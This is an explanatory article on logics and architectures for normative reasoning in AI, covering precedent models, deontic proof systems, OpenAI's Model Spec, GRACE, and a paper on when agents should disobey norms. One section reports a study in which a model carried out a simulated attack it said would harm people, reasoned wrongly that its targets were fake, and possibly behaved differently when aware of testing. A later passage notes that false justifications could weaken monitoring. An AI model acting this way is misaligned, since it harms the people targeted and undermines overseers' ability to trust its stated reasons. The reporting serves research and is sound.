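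Parents, like courts, sometimes disagree. Suppose the mother once kept a child in because it was getting dark, even though the child had finished the homework. The precedents now rank homework both above and below darkness. The original rule requires the whole set of precedents to be consistent, so it would no longer allow any decision about anything. Canavotto studied a weaker requirement, suggested by Horty, that a new decision must not add any *new* inconsistency. When homework and darkness are the only factors, the robot may side with either parent. If the child also has a friend along, the robot must let the child go. Refusing would rank darkness above homework and company together, which contradicts the father's decision and goes further than anything the mother decided.

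Canavotto proved that this requirement always leaves at least one permitted decision, so the robot never faces two contradictory obligations. Standard deontic logic (SDL) does not guarantee this, and neither do some models of precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which two conflicting precedents require a third case to be decided for both the plaintiff and the defendant. Canavotto also found a faster way to check decisions. With ten factors on each side and 50 precedents for each outcome, her method needs at most 150 comparisons, instead of comparing over a million pairs of opposing reasons. Her publication list includes a later journal article on the subject, *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents* (2025), and Horty's book *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) sets out the wider theory.

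Someone has to choose the factors and decide which side each one favours before the mathematics can start. The side can be unclear, since a friend's company might make an evening outside safer or wilder. If the robot's own decisions count as precedents, one poor decision will constrain all the later ones, so a designer might prefer to count only the parents' decisions.

### Precedents for a decision already made

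The childminder uses precedents to decide, so the precedent it cites is also part of the real explanation. A second working group discussed a method by Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma that uses precedents differently. It starts with a classifier, a system trained to sort cases into two classes, and treats the training data as precedents. After the classifier produces an output, a separate algorithm looks for an argument for that output. The argument resembles a debate between lawyers. One side cites a past case with the same outcome, the other points out relevant differences or cites a case with the opposite outcome, and the first side tries to show that the differences do not matter.

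If the survival system predicts that a 50-year-old patient will be alive in five years, the algorithm could cite a 60-year-old with the same illness who survived. An opponent might object that the new patient smokes, and the algorithm would then look for something in the patient's favour that makes up for it.

The argument depends on the training data and the prediction, not on the classifier's inner workings. If one classifier relied on the patient's age and another on the patient's postcode, but both made the same prediction from the same data, the algorithm could justify both predictions with the same precedent. The algorithm therefore cannot help detect bias, which is what the working group wanted explanations to do. It can still be useful as a check. If the closest past cases all had the opposite outcome, a doctor has grounds to doubt the prediction, however the classifier arrived at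 it.

The analogy with law is also looser here than in the childminder's case. The father had authority over his children, and his decision settled what mattered more. A past patient's survival is evidence about the next patient, but it isn't a binding decision. When the training data record human decisions, such as past verdicts or loan approvals, those decisions have whatever authority the people who made them had, and they include those people's mistakes.

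Another difficulty is that many models of precedent go from facts to outcome in one step, while people usually reason through intermediate concepts. For example, a high temperature shows that a child is ill, and illness is a reason to stay in. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) extended one model to several steps. Trevor Bench-Capon, a pioneer of the field, argues that such intermediate factors have no role in how precedents constrain decisions. Canavotto and Horty dispute this in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023).

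Bench-Capon also objects that different facts can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths. For example, a sniffle and a high fever might both make a child "ill", but a robot childminder that considered only whether a child was ill would treat the two children alike. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) replied in defence of van Woerkom's version in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*.

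### Proofs that answer "Why should I?"

When norms are written as formulas, a proof can serve as the explanation. Xavier Parent presented work with Ciabattoni and Nicola Olivetti on system E, Lennart Åqvist's logic of conditional obligation. System E uses the best-worlds reading of O(*B* | *A*), which removes the contradiction from Chisholm's puzzle.

Parent and his co-authors gave E its first analytic sequent calculus. A sequent calculus is a set of rules for constructing proofs. A computer can apply the rules backwards, breaking the claim in question into simpler claims until each is trivially true. "Analytic" means, roughly, that the proof needs only material already in the claim, so the computer doesn't have to invent lemmas and the reader doesn't have to work out where they came from. The program can answer "Why should I do X?" by returning the steps that led to the conclusion.

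For example, suppose that train passengers must wear a mask, O(*mask* | *train*), and that wearing a mask always involves covering your nose. In all the best worlds where a passenger is on a train, they wear a mask, and in every world where they wear a mask, their nose is covered. So their nose is covered in all the best train worlds, which means they should cover it. Each premise is either a norm or a fact, and a passenger who disagrees can see which one to challenge.

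If there is no proof, the failed search yields a counterexample, which is a small set of ranked worlds where the norms hold but the supposed obligation does not. Suppose a passenger asks whether the duty to wear a mask on the train still applies to someone with a medical exemption. A counterexample needs only two worlds, a better one where the passenger has no exemption and wears a mask, and a worse one where the passenger has an exemption and wears none. The general duty holds because the passenger wears a mask in the best world on the train, but in the best world with an exemption the passenger does not. This shows only that the norms supplied do not require the exempt passenger to wear a mask, not that the passenger may leave it off.

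The same counterexample works if we replace "has an exemption" with "is wearing a red coat". System E has no built-in assumption that coats are irrelevant to mask rules, so someone has to state this explicitly. In defeasible deontic logic (DDL), by contrast, a rule applies unless an exception is found. That is more convenient for a machine on a train, but E is stricter about what follows from the norms.

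*Report on “Axiomatizing Conditional Normative Reasoning”* (Parent, 2024) states that deciding whether a formula is valid in E is a co-NP problem. This means that every formula that is not valid has a counterexample that a computer can check quickly, but finding one can take exponential time in the worst case with known methods. Ordinary propositional logic has the same complexity, so adding conditional obligations does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

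Ruling out conflicts between obligations takes more computation. System F does this for any condition that could be true, by adding a principle that also makes "ought implies can" provable. Parent and his colleagues could only place F in co-NEXP, a much larger class, in which a counterexample may be exponentially bigger than the question. They had also found no efficient way to get a counterexample from a failed proof in F. The weaker logic is therefore better for a user who wants to know why an obligation does *not* apply.

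### Many logics inside one

No single deontic logic is generally accepted, and building a separate calculus for each one is a lot of work. LogiKEy, the framework of Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, instead translates deontic logics into classical higher-order logic (HOL), which can express statements about properties and functions as well as individual things. Each sentence of the deontic logic becomes the property of being a world where that sentence is true. "*B* is obligatory given *A*" is then defined in HOL to mean that every best world with property *A* has property *B*. Provers with no built-in rules for obligation can work on the result.

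System E is one of the logics that Parent and Benzmüller encoded in this way, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Sledgehammer, a tool for finding proofs, lists the axioms and lemmas a proof requires, while Nitpick provides a counterexample if it refutes the formula. Parent reports that one proof took 7 milliseconds. A list of axioms answers "Why should I?" less fully than a step-by-step derivation, but the same tools are available for every encoded logic. Parent and Benzmüller also applied the method to the "repugnant conclusion", the philosopher Derek Parfit's puzzle about whether a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one.

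Benzmüller contributed the Dagstuhl Report's one open problem, which is whether HOL is all we need for flexible normative reasoning on computers, or whether there are logics of norms that LogiKEy cannot handle. A common objection to HOL is that it is undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine in finite time whether a given formula is valid. System E is decidable, so translating it into HOL means giving its questions to provers with a weaker guarantee.

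Benzmüller partly rejected the objection by pointing to recent work on speeding up proofs. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2023), which he co-wrote, studies an inference by the logician George Boolos whose proof in first-order logic, which is less expressive than HOL, is far too long to write down. The inference has a short proof in HOL, and automatic provers found one after the researchers supplied suitable abbreviations. So a more expressive logic can make a particular problem easier. This is a good reply for a researcher who is comparing logics and can wait or try a different prover. It helps less with a robot that has to act within a second, because the next proof may not be short.

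### Getting norms out of a traffic code

All these methods need someone to supply the norms in a usable form. Ken Satoh's talk showed that much of this work was still manual in 2023. People had encoded the articles of law for his system by hand. A language-processing program extracted the legally relevant facts from a description of a case, and the system then used PROLEG, a legal programming language, to reach a judgment and explain it.

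Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, want to automate that part as well. Their project AXAIS runs from December 2024 to November 2028 with €594,956 from WWTF, the Vienna Science and Technology Fund. According to WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, the project will combine large language models with logic and legal reasoning to translate long collections of norms into formulas with a clear meaning. WWTF's German summary gives traffic codes as an example. The researchers also plan to derive complex norms from simple decisions, as courts do, which would bring Horty's work on precedent and Ciabattoni's on proofs into one system.

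The project's objection to the alternatives is that encoding norms by hand is impractical, while with a system that learns norms from data, people can't be sure what it has learned or justify its decisions. Formulas are easier to inspect than the weights of a neural network, but someone still has to compare them with the original text. If a language model omits an exception when it formalizes a traffic rule, a prover can derive the wrong obligation, and a driver who asks for the reason will get a logically valid proof of it.

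## Chatbots, robots and the Highway Code: when forbidding single acts is not enough

A working group of nine discussed the "normative competence" of artificial agents and described a recurring pattern. A company launches a machine that uses AI, the machine breaks a norm, and the company changes it so that it can't do that particular thing again. Then the altered machine breaks a different norm in a new situation. According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, the group regarded this cycle of updating and adjusting as a trap that produces machines whose behaviour is neither desirable nor predictable.

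Suppose a delivery robot stops on a kerb ramp to wait for traffic, and blocks a wheelchair user who is trying to get off the road. The manufacturer changes the software so that the robot can never stop on a ramp. A week later a pedestrian falls on a ramp just ahead of the robot, and the robot runs into them. "Don't block the ramp" was a sensible norm with an obvious exception, which the manufacturer removed by turning the norm into a constraint.

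The group described three levels at which designers can intervene instead:

- **Functional level.** Designers restrict the machine or its surroundings so that it cannot break the norm. The manufacturer could use the robot only on a site without kerbs. The group added that nobody can rule out unintended violations entirely.
- **Normative level.** Designers give the machine norms, and it chooses among the actions that comply with them, at least most of the time. The robot might have two norms: keep ramps clear, and don't hit people. The normative supervisor in the Pac-Man experiments works at this level.
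- **Value level.** Designers give the machine values to guide its choices, especially when norms conflict. When the pedestrian falls, the robot is already on the ramp and has to break one of its two norms. If it values safety above convenience, it stops.

A simple priority between the two norms would also make the robot stop. Values become useful when nobody has foreseen the conflict, but the robot then has to recognise for itself that someone's safety is at risk. The group said the choice of level depends on many factors. It planned a joint article introducing the state of the art in normative reasoning for multiagent systems.

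### What the Highway Code leaves to the driver

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester and a member of the group, had worked with Joe Collenette and Michael Fisher on formalising the UK Highway Code. In her talk she described several places where the rules depend on norms outside the law. The Code distinguishes what road users legally "must" do from what they "should" do. A car would be too rigid if it treated every "should" as law, and dangerous, though legal, if it ignored them all.

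Some rules, such as the rule to be considerate to other road users, do not name an act. Slowing down to let a bus pull out may be considerate, but braking hard to do so may not be if another car is close behind. A programmer could try to define what counts as considerate, as the Pac-Man researchers defined what counts as eating a ghost, but their definition only had to cover five actions in a maze.

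Other rules allow too much. Dennis gave the example of driving at night with the headlights off in well-lit areas, which the Code permits but other norms would forbid. A longer list of legal prohibitions would not help a car that must sometimes refrain from something legal.

The psychologist Bertram Malle, also in the group, has studied what people's norms are like and what a robot would need to have them. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), he, Paul Bello and Matthias Scheutz define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, a type of action in a given context. The instruction is a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. Queuing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a common preference, because people don't demand it of each other.

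The demand can be weak or strong, since people may frown on an action or forbid it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz represent this with a number attached to an action in a context, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. "Must" and "should" could then be different points on one scale, and a robot facing a conflict between norms would break the one with the weaker demand. This works better for manners than for law. If most drivers exceed a speed limit and nobody minds, the limit is no longer a norm by this definition, although the police can still enforce it.

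A robot would also have to recognise which context it is in. When the researchers asked people to list the norms for everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms were specific to the scene. Watching people is an imperfect way to learn these norms, because obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action, and common behaviour does not always reflect a norm. On a hot beach, for example, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing is governed by a norm. The researchers therefore proposed that designers supply initial estimates of the norms, which the robot would update by observing people and asking them questions.

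Checking every possible action against every norm would take too much computation. They suggested that the robot first compare a new goal with the short list of duties for its current context and, if the goal is not on the list, ask a person. In 2019 they thought machines could not yet understand scenes well enough for general use, and recommended starting somewhere limited, such as a nursing home. At the seminar, Malle proposed building some of these properties into robots with behaviour trees, branching structures that control which action a robot takes under which conditions.

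### Does a chatbot act on what it knows?

Chatbots have already been trained on a great deal of text about norms, which seems to give them an advantage over Malle's robot. Jan Broersen, a logician at Utrecht University, accepted that ChatGPT might be credited with a weak form of ethical knowledge because it can answer ethical questions. But he argued that it cannot be basing its own behaviour on this knowledge, a problem he called the "ethical knowledge disconnect".

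Broersen based his argument on how companies keep chatbots from misbehaving. The main method at the time was to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. A model trained this way may refuse a harmful request because raters rewarded refusals, without using whatever lets it explain why the request is harmful. Broersen argued that none of the methods then in use did much to fix this disconnect between what a model can explain and what it does. He also suggested that the disconnect might extend beyond ethics, which would matter to anyone who wants to use a language model to control a robot.

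One objection is that some training methods do use a model's ethical knowledge. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the results. Broersen could reply that this uses the knowledge during training but does not ensure that the model will use it when it later acts.

Evidence from 2026 supports at least a weaker version of his claim. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a security incident in simulation. They found that an Anthropic model often carried out an attack even where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

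The test is hard to interpret because the model also often reasoned that its targets were simulated. If that reasoning drove its behaviour, the model may have applied its ethical knowledge to a mistaken view of the facts. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for believing the targets were simulated were invalid, and they still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

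Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of being tested. Even if it is training, the developers may have built better guardrails without connecting them to the model's ethical knowledge. But people also do things they know are wrong, and we do not conclude that their ethical knowledge never guides them. The findings show that a model's stated ethical judgement does not reliably predict its conduct, but not that the two cannot be connected.

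### Values in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI is now relying more on values and judgement. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. Since 29 October 2026, the document has been organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The update removed much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). "Care" includes following relevant social and professional norms, which leaves about as much to judgement as the Highway Code's rule about being considerate.

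The Spec only partly matches the working group's three levels. In the group's terms, its firm safety boundaries are norms rather than constraints at the functional level, because OpenAI trains its models to respect them and a trained model can still cross one. Giving a test computer no route to the internet would be a functional constraint. After its incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

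The group's scheme uses values to settle conflicts between norms, whereas the Spec has a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. *Our approach to the model spec*, written before the October update, explains that OpenAI did not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

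Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A model would most need values in those cases. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

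### A mathematical scale for reasons

An instruction to use good judgement does not explain how to judge. Many philosophers would answer that we should weigh normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action. They often speak of a "balance of reasons", but they have rarely described the scales mathematically. A working group of eight, including Aleks Knoks, Christoph Benzmüller and Leendert van der Torre, tried to do so. As Ciabattoni and colleagues record, its model has six parts:

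- *P*, *I* and *F* are sets of persons, issues (such as possible actions) and features of the situation.
- The function *f* selects the features that serve as reasons for a given person and issue.
- *N* is a set of polarity functions. Each gives a feature a direction: + if it favours the action, − if it counts against it, and 0 if it does neither.
- *D* is a set of deontic functions. Each gives a verdict for a person and an issue: + for obligatory, − for forbidden and 0 for indifferent.

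For the delivery robot, the issue might be whether to stop on the ramp. A pedestrian is lying ahead, a wheelchair user is waiting to use the ramp, and the robot is blue. The function *f* selects the first two features and ignores the colour. The pedestrian gets a + and the wheelchair user a −. If the deontic function simply counts the signs, the two cancel out and it returns 0, so the robot may either stop or not.

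That is clearly the wrong answer, and the group mentioned replacing the signs with numbers as a fix. If the pedestrian counts for +10 and the wheelchair user for −2, the total is +8 and the robot has to stop, though someone still has to choose the numbers. The verdict can also differ between people, because *f* takes a person as well as an issue. For example, a paramedic and a passer-by may have different reasons for stopping on the same ramp.

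The participants acknowledged two limits of the model. It covers only binary choices, so it can determine whether the robot should stop but cannot compare stopping with reversing or steering round the pedestrian. It also leaves out considerations that affect reasons without being reasons themselves. For example, a second ramp nearby might make it less important to keep the first one clear. The group believed researchers could overcome both limits.

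Knoks's own talk covered another complication, second-order reasons, which are reasons for or against treating something else as a reason. If an operator tells the robot to disregard delivery times in icy weather, the robot should leave its deadline out of the weighing. Knoks argued that an existing model by John Horty wrongly treats such an instruction as cancelling the deadline's force. The deadline is still a valid reason, and the customer still has grounds to be disappointed. In the group's model, *f* could leave the deadline out, but the model would not record why.

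### GRACE: keeping the reasons separate from the goal

Kevin Baum, a member of the competence group, has since helped to design an architecture that uses reasons to control AI agents. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to agents in which a single policy handles both goals and norms. People affected by a decision then have no separate norm to challenge, and testers have to check the entire policy. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, divides the work among three modules:

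1. The Moral Module uses explicit logical rules to derive which types of action are permissible, such as "protect private data".
2. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent. It proposes a concrete action, such as dialling a number, that serves its goal and belongs to a permissible type.
3. The Guard checks the proposal and blocks it if it does not comply.

A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the system from outside. With each correction, the advisor states what the agent should have done and why. The Decision-Making Module learns what is permissible before it chooses.

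Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with a rule to protect private data and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they intend to harm themselves and mentions where they are going. The location is private and the patient has expressed no wish, so the assistant protects the data and does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that applied in this case.

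In a second case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule overrides privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits the assistant either to report the risk or to respect the request. The Decision-Making Module proposes calling for help, and the Guard checks that the number is suitable.

The first case looks a lot like the trap the competence group described, since the correction comes only after something has gone wrong. But the Moral Module adds a reason instead of a fixed ban, and a stronger reason can later override it. The second case shows a weakness, because the hardest moral decision falls to the module that pursues the agent's goal, although GRACE is supposed to keep moral decisions separate from the pursuit of goals. Jahn and colleagues point out that this module can estimate how serious the danger is and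 whether intervention would work, but a designer might prefer to send such conflicts to the Moral Advisor.

They also criticise purely rule-based systems, including the normative supervisor, for needing a fixed set of rules that captures all the moral complexity in advance. GRACE needs some initial rules too, but it can add more case by case, much as courts do in Horty's work on precedent.

A ranking of rules doesn't show when several weak reasons together outweigh a strong one, and standard nonmonotonic logics struggle to add reasons together. To address this, Joris Graff presented a framework that gives reasons numerical weights and can learn from examples. He presented it at *NoRA*, a workshop on normative reasons and AI that Baum co-organised in June 2026.

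GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. The researchers are building a full version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent down or harms its performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, and how well the system can use advice from real people.

### When should a machine disobey?

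Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an intelligent agent should also be able to break norms on purpose. They distinguish four kinds of disobedience by the agent's reasons, whether it wants to be seen, and whether it accepts punishment, and say that the institution enforcing the norms should respond to each kind differently. Van der Torre is a co-author, and the paper credits two later Dagstuhl seminars, 25271 and 25272.

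| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Impose the penalty and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the violation but waive or reduce the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post breast-health images that a platform bans as explicit | Impose the penalty and record the protest as a reason to review the rule |
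| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Impose the penalty, disregard the case when reforming rules, and review the penalties |

The delivery robot that stops on the ramp would be a justified exception, and so would the paper's robot guide dog, which refuses to lead its owner across the road because a car is running a red light. The institution still records a violation in both cases. In the example of the holiday cottage by the sea, by contrast, the exception meant that putting up the fence broke no rule.

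The paper also describes how an agent could decide whether to disobey. The agent compares its options in pairs so that, unlike the 2023 model, it can choose among more than two. Each reason has two weights, one for how strongly it supports an option and one for how strongly it counts against the alternative. An option is acceptable if its support is at least as strong as the case against it.

In the example, an activist compares open protest with obedience. Support for protest totals 8 and the case against it totals 3, so protest is acceptable. Support for obedience totals 4 and the case against it totals 5, so obedience is not. The result is sensitive to these numbers, which Slavkovik and colleagues chose for illustration. If the threat of a ban counted for 3 instead of 2 in favour of obedience, obedience would be acceptable too.

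The institution in this scheme relies heavily on the reasons agents give. It accepts a justification if it is relevant, fits the agent's account of events, and does not contradict reliable evidence. A language model that produces plausible but false justifications could pass this test, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Slavkovik and colleagues assume for now that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave appeals against its decisions to future work. They did not build a prototype because they thought a toy system would reveal no more about the design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis would.

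They also warn against turning norms into constraints on people, which is tempting in digital environments because it is easy. A platform could block every image its rules forbid before anyone sees it. The activists could then no longer protest by breaking the rule, and the platform would lose one of the signs that the rule needs to change.
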